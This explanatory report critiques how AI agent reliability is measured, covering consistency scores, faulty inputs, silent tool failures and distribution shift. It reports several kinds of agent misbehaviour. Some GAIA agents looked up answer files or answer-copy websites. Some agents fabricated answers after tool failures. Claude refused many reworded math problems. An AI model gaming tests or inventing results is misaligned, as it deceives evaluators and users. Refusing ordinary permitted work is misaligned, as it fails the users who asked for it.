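### What outcome consistency measures

An agent's outcome consistency is higher when its repeated runs agree, whether they succeed or fail. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeds 79.5% of the time and Claude 3 Haiku fails 79.5% of the time, yet their outcome consistency is similar, at 0.83 and 0.76. Haiku is fairly consistent mainly because it repeatedly fails the same tasks.

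The published scores are enough to estimate pass^k. They fit three runs per task, although the paper describes five. GPT-5.5's 79.5% is 62 successes in 78 attempts (26 × 3), and no whole number of successes in 130 attempts (26 × 5) rounds to it. The scores of the other six agents in the table also fit three runs. If each task was run three times, GPT-5.5 got the same result every time on 21 of the 26 tasks, and Haiku did on 19. GPT-5.5 solved 18 or 19 tasks in all three runs, for a pass^3 of about 70%. Haiku solved between one and three tasks in all three runs, for a pass^3 of 12% at most. Someone choosing between the two agents would learn far more from pass^3 than from outcome consistency.

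High accuracy also raises the minimum possible outcome consistency, as the previous section explained. At an average accuracy of p, the minimum is (2p − 1)², which is 0.64 at 90% accuracy and 0.96 at 99%. When a new model is both more accurate and more consistent than the last one, some of the gain in consistency may come from the higher accuracy alone. GPT-5.5's outcome consistency is higher than GPT-5.2's by only the equivalent of a single task, even though its minimum is 0.35 and GPT-5.2's is 0.04.

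Small numbers of runs inflate the score as well. Take an agent that succeeds on each run with the probability of a coin flip, so that its true score is zero. Five flips have 32 equally likely sequences. Two are unanimous and score 1, ten split four to one and score 0.36, and twenty split three to two and score 0.04. The average is 0.2:

(2 × 1 + 10 × 0.36 + 20 × 0.04) / 32 = 0.2

In general, if C is the true outcome consistency and K is the number of runs, the measured score averages C + (1 − C)/K. With three runs, the coin-flipping agent scores 0.33. A tester can correct the measured score by multiplying it by K, subtracting 1, and dividing by K − 1. With five runs, a measured 0.84 becomes 0.80 and a measured 0.58 becomes 0.48. The correction doesn't change the ranking of agents that had the same number of runs, but it matters when a tester compares results from three runs with results from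 five.

An earlier version of the formula had a different problem, in that every task with mixed results scored zero. As Princeton's *Methodology* sets out, the formula divided one estimate of the variation between runs by another that was always smaller. This gave these tasks negative scores, which the software rounded up to zero. Rabanser and colleagues used this version when they reported outcome consistency between 30% and 75% in their blog post about the preprint. Four readers noticed the error independently, and the researchers corrected the formula for the final paper. The old scores are still usable as a measure of the share of tasks on which all the runs agreed.

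### What the robustness ratio hides

Because the score is capped at 1, a reader can't tell whether an agent that scores 1.00 did equally well under changed conditions or improved. Rewording can improve results. In the study by Cao and colleagues described earlier, ChatGPT did better on average across all the wordings than on the originals, and a paraphrase that names Paris instead of describing it should make a question easier.

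The cap also makes agents look more fragile than they are, because it lowers chance results above 1 to 1 but leaves those below 1 unchanged. Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of success on every task, whatever the wording, so its true ratio is 1. If a tester gives it 78 attempts at the original tasks and 78 at reworded ones, its capped score will average about 0.95.

That error is large compared with the differences in the table. GPT-5.2's paraphrase score of 0.87 is consistent with 41 successes on the reworded tasks and 47 on the originals. A difference of six successes out of 78 could easily be luck. GAIA has more than six times as many tasks, so its scores are better evidence that agents really differ in how they respond to paraphrases.

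A ratio can also make a weak agent's small losses look large. The least accurate agent on GAIA solved 12.9% of the tasks and scored 0.66 for paraphrases, a loss of about four percentage points. GPT-5.5 scored 0.91 but lost nearly six points, from 62.8% to about 57%. The ratio is better for judging what share of its ability an agent keeps, but the difference in points is more useful to a company that wants to know how many more requests will fail.

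### Does the overall score measure one thing?

The overall score weights consistency, predictability and robustness equally. A reviewer of the preprint on PREreview, a site for public reviews of research papers, objected that the researchers gave no principle for choosing weights to suit a particular use. The reviewer also asked whether the measures were independent, since the overall score would count the same quality twice if consistent models also tended to be well calibrated.

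The GAIA scores allow a rough check of whether two of the measures are related. Across the 15 agents, the correlation between outcome consistency and robustness to paraphrases is about −0.1, so agents that gave steady results on repeated runs were no better than the others at handling new wording. With so few agents, the true correlation could still be moderate in either direction, but one would expect a positive correlation if both scores reflected a single quality called reliability. Accuracy correlates somewhat more strongly with each measure, at about 0.3 with outcome consistency and 0.4 with robustness to paraphrases.

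Predictability depends partly on accuracy too. An agent that always reports 100% confidence gets a predictability score equal to its accuracy, so it can raise that score just by solving more tasks. A score of 0.75 is also easier to get than it appears, because an agent can reach it by reporting 50% confidence after every task, without knowing anything about its own performance. Ten of the 15 agents on GAIA scored below 0.75.

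These features make it harder to interpret the main comparison that Rabanser and colleagues emphasise, that reliability has risen much more slowly than accuracy. Most agents already score close to 1 on two of the three robustness measures, so those scores have little room to rise, and even an agent that succeeds or fails by coin flip gets some credit for consistency. A gain of 0.05 in overall reliability could therefore represent more or less progress than a gain of five points in accuracy. The individual results are easier to use. For instance, GPT-5.5 still succeeds on some runs and fails on others for about a fifth of the airline tasks, even though the tasks don't change between runs.

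### What happened when the faulty tasks were gone

Princeton's *Benchmark* notes on the 26 remaining airline tasks describe several kinds of error in the 24 that the group left out, including answer keys with the wrong passenger details, vague instructions, and requests for flights on dates that had already passed. Some answer keys required the agent to break the airline's rules, for example by cancelling a booking that the policy did not allow it to cancel.

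These tasks made up close to half of the original benchmark, and agents had lost marks on them at least partly because of errors in the benchmark. Removing them raised accuracy considerably. GPT-5.2 at its "xhigh" reasoning setting solved 51.6% of all 50 tasks, according to Princeton's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, original)*, and 67.7% of the 26 sound ones. The accuracy of OpenAI's older model o1 rose from 49.6% to 72.3% in Princeton's *Agent* summary.

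Calibration also improved, from 0.68 to 0.81 for GPT-5.2. An agent that handles a request correctly and says so will look overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Predictability and safety improved for almost all the agents, but consistency and robustness didn't improve reliably.

This makes sense because the measures compare an agent's results with each other. If the answer key requires a forbidden cancellation and the agent rightly refuses in all five runs, the grader records five failures. Accuracy falls, but outcome consistency for that task is a perfect 1. Robustness can also stay the same, because a faulty key may lower accuracy by a similar proportion before and after rewording. Vague tasks can reduce consistency, since an agent may reasonably interpret them differently from one run to the next. For GPT-5.2, the share of tasks on which all runs agreed rose from 44% (22 of 50) to 54%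 (14 of 26) after the clean-up. This is consistent with some of the faulty tasks having caused inconsistency, but the numbers of tasks are small.

GAIA had the opposite problem, because agents could sometimes find the answers. The researchers found that each task's file also contained its solution and was in a folder the agent could open. File paths revealed the benchmark's name, and some agents went straight to websites hosting copies of the answers. The researchers closed these routes before producing the final results. An agent that looks up an answer can seem very robust, since the answer stays the same however a tester words the question.

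### Is sensitivity to wording an artefact of scoring?

*Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) argues that much of the prompt sensitivity researchers have measured comes from rigid scoring of answers. For example, a model might reply "Paris" to one version of a question and "It's the French capital, Paris" to another. A grader that accepts only an exact match with "Paris" will mark the second reply wrong, so measured accuracy falls even though the rewording changed only how the answer was phrased.

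GAIA is open to this criticism because it compares the agent's answer with a key and allows only for some differences in formatting. A casual rewording might well draw a casual answer, which the grader could reject even if it is correct. The grader for the airline tasks checks only the database, not what the agent says. If rigid text matching were the whole explanation, paraphrases should not lower scores on those tasks.

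Five agents in the table, GPT-5.5 and the four Gemini models, have identifiable scores on both benchmarks. Their average relative loss from paraphrasing was about 17% on GAIA and 12% on the airline tasks. The larger loss on GAIA could be partly due to scoring, but it fits equally well with the researchers' explanation that a misreading can lead to more errors in open-ended tasks. The 12% loss can't come from text matching, but some of it probably comes from the cap and from chance, so the airline results alone are inconclusive.

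The household agent from the first section is stronger evidence. The game checks where the objects end up, so no grader could have misread an answer when synonyms made the agent fail. Cao and colleagues also compared paraphrases without using an answer key, and they still found a large gap between the original wordings and the worst ones, although chance may have contributed to it.

So rigid scoring probably explains some of the sensitivity found on question-and-answer tests, but much less of the sensitivity found when agents have to act. A tester can measure its effect by regrading saved replies with a more flexible method, such as a person or another model that judges meaning. The second grader needs checking too, since a lenient one could accept wrong answers.

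Strict scoring is sometimes the right choice. If the agent's output goes to a program that can only parse a single number, a correct number inside a sentence can break that program, so a change of phrasing that a human reader would overlook is a real failure.

### How many trials does high reliability take?

The strictest target the Princeton researchers mention for high-stakes autonomous work is 99.999% accuracy, which allows one failure in 100,000 tasks. Showing that an agent meets it would take far more testing than was done in any of the studies above.

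Suppose an agent's true failure rate is f and its trials are independent. The chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − f)^n. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below f, a tester needs enough clean trials that an agent with a failure rate of f would have had at most a 5% chance of producing them:

(1 − f)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f) ≈ 3/f

Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 trials if none fail, about 474,000 if one fails, and about 630,000 if two fail. An agent that handles 10,000 requests a day would complete 300,000 in a month, but somebody would have to check every result accurately enough to notice one failure among 100,000. A benchmark with errors in 24 of its 50 answer keys or task descriptions cannot be used to check results that accurately.

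Repeating a small benchmark is not enough. Running each of the 26 airline tasks about 11,500 times would give 300,000 trials, but the result would apply only to those 26 tasks. For new requests of the same kind, the effective sample size is closer to 26. An agent that solved all 26 tasks on every run could still fail on about 11% of new requests, at the same level of confidence.

The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble the work the agent will do. If all 300,000 requests use the benchmark's wording, the result doesn't extend to customers who write "pls" and "w/". If every tool works during the test, the result doesn't extend to a day when the booking system is down. A developer who updates the model has to run the trials again. No number of randomly chosen requests can establish a failure rate against an attacker, because an attacker doesn't choose requests at random.

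## How much do agents lose when their instructions, context or tools are faulty?

Besides its user's request, an agent may work from written procedures, notes from an earlier conversation, and descriptions of its tools, any of which can be incomplete, cluttered or wrong. Researchers measure the effect of these faults by running a task as written, then running it again with one controlled change. This paired design uses the same task in both runs, so differences in difficulty between tasks can't explain a difference in score.

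The changed task must still be solvable. In an example from *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026), an agent has to calculate how much value an acquisition adds to the buyer. The market values the buyer at 17.1 times its earnings, and the buyer is paying 4.5 times earnings for a company that earns $466 million, so the answer is (17.1 − 4.5) × 466, or $5,871.6 million. The researchers deleted the 17.1 from the agent's notes, but it still appeared twice in a slide deck the agent could open, and a simulated user would have supplied it on request. The agent did not look it up or ask for it. It reported the purchase price, 4.5 × 466, or $2,097 million, instead of the value the deal adds.

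### Four places for a fault and three kinds of fault

Xu and colleagues crossed four parts of an agent's input with three kinds of fault, which gives twelve combinations. They illustrate these with a programming task:

| Part of the input | Missing | Redundant | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's request | No time limit for stored data | An old request at the end | The wrong branch of the code |
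| Procedures | No mention of a required approval | An obsolete review process beside the current one | "Merge before test" |
| Carried-over context | No record of an earlier error | Talk about an unrelated project | A setting credited to the wrong module |
| Tool descriptions | No mention of a required argument | Duplicate names for one tool | "search-code" for a tool called "search_code" |

A language model writes each change. Another model then checks that the change affects only one part of the input, that the goal is the same and still achievable, and that the task still runs. If the change removes something essential, the agent can get credit by asking the simulated user for it.

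These faults are harder than a random sample of everyday mistakes would be, because the prompt used to generate them specifies wording that a careless agent will follow and a careful one will question. The results therefore estimate the loss when a misleading fault is present, while the loss in ordinary use also depends on how often such faults occur. If an agent scores 70 on clean requests and 55 on faulty ones, and one request in ten is faulty, its average score is 68.5, a loss of 1.5 points.

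The researchers took 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks. APEX-Agents covers investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and gives partial credit. Toolathlon covers long tasks that use several software applications, and each run either passes or fails. Ten models attempted every task once without faults and once with each of the twelve faults, so each model had 300 faulty runs per benchmark.

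### What the ten models lost

All ten models did worse with faults on both benchmarks. Six of them serve as examples:

| Model | APEX-Agents, clean | Faulty | Relative loss | Toolathlon, clean | Faulty | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 85.5 | 80.6 | 5.7% | 34.0 | 29.7 | 12.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 | 68.2 | 15.8% | 32.0 | 28.3 | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 | 47.0 | 46.6% | 28.0 | 21.4 | 23.6% |
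| Kimi-K3 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 2.5% | 32.0 | 23.0 | 28.1% |
| Hunyuan-3-High | 64.0 | 54.1 | 15.5% | 16.0 | 8.3 | 48.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 64.0 | 36.4 | 43.1% | 12.0 | 7.1 | 40.8% |
| Average of all ten | 70.3 | 55.0 | 21.8% | 25.0 | 18.4 | 26.4% |

The average fell by 15.3 points on APEX-Agents and 6.6 points on Toolathlon, but the relative loss was larger on Toolathlon because the models started out solving far fewer tasks there.

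Hunyuan-3-High and Qwen3.8-Max had the same clean score on APEX-Agents, so a buyer who saw only that score would think them equally good. Their relative losses were:

Hunyuan-3-High: (64.0 − 54.1) / 64.0 = 15.5%

Qwen3.8-Max: (64.0 − 36.4) / 64.0 = 43.1%

On Toolathlon the order reverses, and Hunyuan-3-High loses the larger share. Other models moved even further. Kimi-K3 had the smallest relative loss of the ten on APEX-Agents but came sixth on Toolathlon, while Claude Opus 5 went from sixth to first. The correlation between the two rankings is about 0.05, so a model's place in one says almost nothing about its place in the other. (Xu and colleagues found only a weak link between these losses and general capability.)

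The most damaging fault also depended on the benchmark. Among the five models with a full breakdown, faulty procedures and redundant material did the most harm on APEX-Agents. On Toolathlon, leaving something out of the user's request did far more harm than any other combination.

### How far can 25 tasks rank models?

These results can distinguish the models with the largest and smallest losses, but not those in between. Hunyuan-3-High's clean score of 16.0 on Toolathlon means it solved four of 25 tasks, with one attempt at each. If it had solved three, its relative loss would have been 31% and it would have ranked seventh. If it had solved five, its loss would have been 59% and it would have ranked last. The 300 faulty runs don't remove this problem, because they reuse the same 25 tasks, each with only one clean attempt for comparison.

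Kimi-K3's loss of 2.5% also calls for caution, because its clean score on APEX-Agents was 40.0, well below the 68.0 of its predecessor, Kimi-K2.6. If chance lowered that score, Kimi-K3's true loss is larger. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's fall from 88.0 to 47.0 is too large to be explained by chance.

Noise also weakens the evidence that robustness differs between the benchmarks. Two noisy rankings of the same models will disagree even if the true order is identical, so the true correlation is probably higher than the measured 0.05.

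The researchers also chose the Toolathlon tasks non-randomly, keeping only the 25 of the benchmark's 79 for which every run finished within their computing budget. That may have excluded tasks on which faults sent agents into long loops, in which case the true loss would be higher.

### Successful runs can cost more

Success rates don't measure the extra work an agent does to get round a fault. Hunyuan-3-High's successful runs with faults used 73% more tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) on average than its successful clean runs, and the number of successes per million tokens fell by 44%. The median barely changed, because most successful runs used about as many tokens as before, while a few used far more and raised the average. An operator who pays by the token would therefore need to budget for these rare runs or stop them early.

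### Did the agents notice?

Xu and colleagues read the full record of 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed a faulty task after solving the clean version. In 27, the agent never said that anything might be wrong. In two, it briefly expressed doubt. In the remaining run, it identified a problem, decided that it couldn't finish and stopped without asking the user or checking the source. It never raised the possibility that someone had altered its input. The most common mistake, in 13 runs, was to accept a bad value and carry it into the final answer.

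The audit is good evidence of how these failures unfold, but it doesn't establish how often agents notice faults, because an agent that noticed a fault and worked around it would have succeeded and been left out of the sample. Some of the 30 failures may not be due to the fault, since an agent that solves a task 80% of the time will fail one repeat in five with nothing changed. The audit also covers little of the model's biggest loss, which was on APEX-Agents. The model's score fell 41 points there over 300 runs, which is equivalent to losing full credit on 123 of them, but only ten of the audited failures come from those runs.

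### Rewording and broken tools together

In real use, a request can be oddly worded while a service is also failing. Gupta's ReliabilityBench varies both together and repeats each task. It measures an agent's reliability as R(k, ε, λ), its pass^k score when the rewording has strength ε and tool faults have intensity λ. At ε = 0.1, requests are changed with synonyms, new date formats and reordered requirements. At ε = 0.2, Gupta adds paraphrases, irrelevant details and corrections partway through the request. At λ = 0.2, about one tool call in six goes wrong.

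Gupta tested two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Gemini's success rate fell from 96.9% with the original wording to 88.1% with the stronger rewording, a relative loss of 9%. Both rates include runs with tool faults, since they match 155 and 141 successes out of 160, the number of runs at each level of rewording with and without faults combined.

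Gupta reports 84.0% with the stronger rewording and tool faults combined. No whole number of the 80 runs in that condition gives this percentage, so it is at best approximate and can't show whether rewording and tool faults make each other worse. Each task also had only two runs per condition, which is too few to learn much about consistency across repeated runs.

Gupta also tested each kind of tool fault separately. Agents succeeded in 98.75% of runs when the only fault was a timeout, and in 93.75% when the only fault was a service refusing calls that came too fast. Gupta concludes that these refusals do the most damage, but the difference between the two results is four runs out of 80.

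### Faults chosen to do damage

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *AgentNoiseBench*, with 24 models and four runs per task. The tasks covered customer service, everyday errands such as food delivery, and questions that require searching. They sorted faults from logs of real conversations into user faults, such as vague or contradictory requests, and tool faults, such as failed calls and wrong data. They then had a language model generate examples, and revised its instructions to make the faults as harmful as possible to a strong reference agent while keeping the tasks solvable. All the models faced faults from the same generator.

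The average relative loss was 20.8%. Because the researchers selected faults that did harm, ordinary faults of the same kinds would probably cause smaller losses. Tool faults did more damage than user faults. On τ²-bench, a successor to the customer service test τ-bench, GPT-5.2 solved 81% of clean tasks, 72% with faulty users and 61% with faulty tools. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model can often guess what a confused customer means but not what a database contains. Users who contradicted themselves caused more failures than vague users.

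Some of the detailed results look unreliable. In one table of search scores, GPT-3.5 and two much newer DeepSeek models have identical results in all six columns, which is almost certainly a copying error. The overall averages are based on many more runs, so they are safer to use.

### Announced and silent faults

These losses seem to conflict with the Princeton study, in which tool failures barely affected most agents. The contrast is sharpest for false tool descriptions, which lowered Hunyuan-3-High's success rate by 21.1 points in tests by Xu and colleagues. The rate fell by 4.3 points when they added a tool that didn't exist and by 5.3 when they removed a real one.

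They point out that a tool with a false description still runs without an error message, so the agent gets no signal that it has misunderstood what the tool does, whereas an agent that calls a nonexistent tool finds out at once. This explanation is plausible, but the differences it accounts for come from very few tasks. The 21.1-point drop is a net loss of four tasks out of 19, and the other two changes each caused a net loss of one task. Tool descriptions as a whole were not the most damaging part of the input on either benchmark.

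Studies of faulty tool outputs provide better evidence. An *announced* fault comes with an error message, while a *silent* one returns something that looks normal but is wrong. In the Princeton test, Rabanser and colleagues made 90% of the faults explicit errors and the rest truncated, garbled or empty responses. None was a plausible wrong answer, so the test barely covered silent faults.

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) compared announced and silent tool faults. Six models worked through 24 tasks, and in each faulty run the testing software interfered with one tool call. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of runs when the fault was announced and in 58.8% when it was silent. They reported a problem in 26.8% of runs when the call had worked. If false alarms are as common in faulty runs, agents actually detected about 88% of announced faults and 44% of silent ones.

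Agents that miss a fault often then use the bad data. *PlanBench-XL* (2026), which compares models, reports that agents reused the faulty value in 42.2% of the follow-up steps after a silent failure, but never reused an error message in this way.

Yet announced failures were the most damaging tool fault in the tests by Wang and colleagues. An error message signals a fault but doesn't supply the missing data. The agent also needs a way to recover, which is easy if a second call works and hard if the tool is permanently unavailable. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) separated these two factors on 400 tasks. Its silent faults were correctly formatted responses with impossible or wrong contents, such as a negative number of items in stock. The percentages below are success rates, and "warned" means that the prompt included a warning that tools might fail.

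| Agent | No fault | Announced, temporary | Announced, permanent | Silent, temporary | Silent, permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0% | 49.0% | 27.0% | 5.8% | 6.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, warned | 76.3% | 75.5% | 39.5% | 27.8% | 25.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3% | 59.8% | 30.0% | 6.8% | 9.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, warned | 68.8% | 65.3% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 34.0% |

How much agents lose depends on both whether the fault is announced and whether it is permanent. Without a warning, agents did best when the fault was announced and temporary, the kind the Princeton agents mostly faced. They did much worse when an announced fault was permanent, which may explain the results of Wang and colleagues. When the fault was silent, permanence made little difference, presumably because an agent that doesn't notice a fault won't retry the call anyway. A false tool description is both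 silent and permanent, so it probably does serious harm, but Xu and colleagues tested too few cases to confirm this.

Graders can also miss silent faults. Kraishan compared the final state of the simulated environment in each run with that of a fault-free run by the same model. Two fault-free runs matched only 63.3% of the time. Runs with a silent fault matched a fault-free run almost as often, at 60.4%, while runs with a missing tool did so only 39.9% of the time. The silent faults still did harm. Kraishan explains that when the agent only reads a wrong value, the error changes what it tells the user but not what it does to the environment. A test that checks only the final database, as the Princeton airline tasks do, would pass an agent that made the right booking but quoted the wrong price.

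### Can a warning or an outside check help?

The warning in the table raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate on silent, temporary faults from 6.8% to 43.3%. The agent could evidently recover from many of these faults but missed them without the warning. Kraishan gave two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 a milder instruction, to check briefly whether each result was as expected, and it made no difference. A specific warning may work better than a general request to be careful, but the two studies used different models and tasks, so this is only a guess.

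Some agents make up an answer when a tool fails. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) found that this happened in 6% to 26% of runs with a fault, typically because the agent accepted the bad data the first time it saw it. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that agents almost always reported a failure honestly when it was explicit in the tool's response. Adding one sentence to the prompt that named a failure state the agent could report cut dishonest answers about tenfold.

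Many real services fail without returning an error. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) tested 15 public research databases using queries with plausible mistakes, such as a misspelt filter. Eleven gave a normal-looking answer to at least one faulty query, for instance by ignoring the filter and returning a number for the whole database. The researchers built software that checks results before the agent uses them. When it attached a warning to a suspect number, agents still gave a wrong answer 70.1% of the time. That fell to 18.2% when the prompt also allowed them to answer "cannot be determined", and to 1.7% when the software withheld the number. The software prevents wrong answers by making the agent abstain, so the user still doesn't get the number they asked for.

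## Do scores on familiar tests carry over to unfamiliar ones?

The studies described so far mostly changed a task without changing its answer. Testers can also collect new questions of the same kind and check whether a model scores as well on them. The clearest early evidence comes from image classifiers, programs that name what a photograph shows.

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and by 2019 researchers had been comparing classifiers on the same test images for almost ten years. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set by following the original procedure. They took photographs uploaded to the same website in a similar period and hired online workers to check the labels under the original instructions. They also built a new test set for CIFAR-10, a collection of much smaller pictures.

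Every classifier did worse on the new pictures. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet classifier dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%.

Chance can't explain this, because with 10,000 new ImageNet pictures it would rarely move a score by more than one point. The results also count against a more worrying explanation, that years of tuning against the same test had produced classifiers that suited those particular pictures. If that were so, the newest classifiers, which had been tuned the most, should have gained little on the new pictures. Each extra point on the old ImageNet test came with about 1.1 extra points on the new one, and the ranking of the classifiers barely changed.

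The remaining explanation was the pictures themselves. When Recht and colleagues kept only the easiest photographs from their pool of candidates, models scored almost exactly as they had on the original test. Small decisions about which correctly labelled pictures to keep had therefore changed accuracy by more than ten points.

### Effective robustness

The rebuilt test also shows a problem with relative loss. AlexNet, an early neural network, fell from 56.5% to 44.0% on ImageNet, a relative loss of 22%. The best classifier's relative loss was 13%, so it looks much more robust. But the scores of all the classifiers lie close to one line:

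new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

The line gives 42.5% for AlexNet and 71.8% for the best classifier, and both scored slightly higher. The newer classifier lost a smaller share of its accuracy than AlexNet did, but no smaller than one would expect from any classifier that accurate.

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed a measure that allows for this. *Effective robustness* is a model's shifted accuracy minus the shifted accuracy that its clean accuracy would predict:

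ρ = S − β(C)

C is clean accuracy, S is shifted accuracy, and β(C) is the shifted accuracy predicted by a line fitted to models whose developers took no special steps to make them robust. A model on the line has an effective robustness of zero.

Taori and colleagues illustrate the idea with two models. Model F scores 80% on the original test and 75% on the shifted one, while model G scores 90% and 76%. With the ImageNet line above as β, their effective robustness is:

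F: 75 − (1.11 × 80 − 20.2) = 75 − 68.6 = +6.4 points

G: 76 − (1.11 × 90 − 20.2) = 76 − 79.7 = −3.7 points

G is still the better choice for labeling the shifted pictures, because it gets more of them right. F is more interesting to a researcher, since whatever its developers did differently might also help a more accurate model.

Few real methods had that effect. Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models, many of which were trained to withstand noise, blur or deliberate alterations. Most of these methods produced little or no effective robustness on natural shifts, such as new photographs and video frames. The main exception was training on larger and more varied sets of pictures. On newly collected pictures, the main models trained this way scored only one or two points above the line, and one trained on 300 million pictures scored slightly below it. Another model trained on extra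 data did better on two tests that counted its worst result among several neighbouring video frames, scoring 2.4 and 7.4 points above the line.

A positive score can also be misleading. Models trained to resist tiny malicious changes scored an average of +6.7 points on one of these video tests. But the ones that used ResNet-50, a standard design, were on average 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than ResNet-50 models without this training. The training had lowered their clean accuracy so much that even poor accuracy on the shifted frames was higher than predicted.

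### Why do the scores fall on a line?

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) used more than 3,000 models to check how common this pattern is. They measured fit with R², the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for. R² was 0.997 for 1,060 models on one rebuilt version of CIFAR-10, and 0.984 for models that classified satellite images from later years than their training data. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but not off it.

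For shifts like these, accuracy on the new pictures largely follows accuracy on the ordinary test. A developer who raises the ordinary score can expect the other to rise too, and a buyer who knows the ordinary score can predict the other well, though it will be lower.

The line must curve at low scores because the ImageNet formula above would give a negative accuracy for any classifier scoring below about 18%. Miller and colleagues therefore rescaled accuracy with the function Φ⁻¹, which converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. On this scale, 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% becomes about 2.

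They also worked out a simple case in which a straight line on that scale must appear. The data form two round clouds of points in a space with very many dimensions, one cloud for each class, and a classifier draws a flat boundary between them. Its accuracy depends on how many standard deviations separate the centre of each cloud from the boundary. The shift multiplies the distance between the centres by α, multiplies the spread of the clouds by γ, and nudges the centres in a random direction. Then, almost exactly:

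Φ⁻¹(S) = (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(C)

If the centres move to 0.7 times their original distance and the spread stays the same, a classifier with 95% clean accuracy falls to 87.5%, and one with 80% falls to 72.2%. The random nudge barely affects accuracy because, with so many dimensions, a random direction is almost parallel to any particular boundary. An attacker who knows the classifier could push the points straight across the boundary, and the formula would no longer hold. The mathematics therefore supports a link between clean and shifted accuracy only when nobody has chosen the shift to make the model fail.

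### Where the line breaks

Under some shifts, accuracy on familiar data barely predicts accuracy on unfamiliar data, even without an attacker. Miller and colleagues trained models to find breast cancer in images of tissue, then tested them on images from a hospital that had contributed no training data and that stained and scanned its samples differently. Among models with 95% accuracy on images like those used in training, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. The range remained wide when the researchers averaged each type of model's results over ten training runs.

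The link was also weak (R² of 0.44) when the researchers added simple random noise to CIFAR-10 pictures. As their theory had suggested, the link was much stronger (R² of 0.93) when the noise had the same statistical pattern as the pictures. One version of a wildlife-photo test also lacked the strong link.

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that models that do better on familiar data can do worse on unfamiliar data when the training data are noisy and contain many irrelevant features.

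The line relating scores on familiar and unfamiliar tests can also bend because of how testers choose the questions. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that a particular ResNet-50 model got wrong. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it, while scores rose steeply among more accurate models. A jump in scores on such a test may therefore overstate how suddenly models improved, because the test leaves out questions that would have shown earlier progress.

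It is unclear which line, if any, language models should follow. In most of the image experiments, developers trained each classifier on one known collection, so it was clear which pictures were familiar. When Miller and colleagues tested ImageNet classifiers on CIFAR-10 without further training, the results fell off the usual line, closer to equal accuracy on the old and rebuilt tests. People also mostly use language models without training them for the particular task. And because the training data cover much of the internet, they may include the old test questions and their answers.

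### Rewritten mathematics problems

New mathematics questions are easy to make, because a tester can change a problem and calculate the new answer. One method turns each problem into a template with blanks for the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues did this with school word problems in their 2024 test, GSM-Symbolic, and the models of the time did worse when only the numbers changed.

Changing the numbers in a problem leaves the solution method intact. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) separates such *simple* changes from *hard* ones, which look just as small but stop the old method from working. According to *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025), the problems in *MATH-Perturb* come from the most difficult level of MATH, a widely used set of competition-style questions.

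An invented problem shows the difference:

| Version | Problem | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | A rectangle has a perimeter of 20. What is its largest possible area? | 25 |
| Simple change | A rectangle has a perimeter of 28. What is its largest possible area? | 49 |
| Hard change | A rectangle has a perimeter of 28 and is at least three times as long as it is wide. What is its largest possible area? | 36.75 |

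The shortcut "make it a square" solves the first two versions but fails on the third, where the best rectangle is 10.5 by 3.5. A model that relies on this shortcut would seem robust if the tester changed only the numbers.

By 2026, the strongest models could handle at least some superficial changes to familiar problems. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) tested eight models on problems from AIME, a US mathematics competition, after applying 13 mechanical changes to the text. The leading commercial models mostly kept their accuracy, apart from Claude, which refused to answer many of the altered prompts. The accuracy of reasoning models with openly available weights fell by as much as 54% on average, and some changes reduced it to zero.

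The drops persisted in open models but had mostly disappeared in the leading ones. Claude's results need separate treatment because a refusal scores the same as a wrong answer but doesn't show whether the model can do the mathematics. A refusal still fails a user who wanted an answer. The tests altered the text of known problems, so the results are weak evidence of how the same models would handle a hard change in the *MATH-Perturb* sense.

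### Memorised answers, harder questions or a failure to generalise?

Suppose a model scores 90% on an old test and 75% on a new one. It may have memorised some of the old answers, it may have learned methods that only work on questions like the old ones, or the new questions may be harder. More than one of these can be true.

Memorisation raises the old score without raising the new one. A model that can solve 80% of questions unaided, and has also memorised three in every ten of the old ones, will score 86% on the old test (0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 80) but 80% on an equally difficult new one. If testers use models trained before the old test appeared to fit a line predicting new scores from old ones, this model will fall below the line, which means it has negative effective robustness. If the new questions are harder, the earlier models also score lower on them, so the line itself is lower. The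 comparison gets worse as the old test ages, because the only models that can't have seen it are much weaker than the model being checked.

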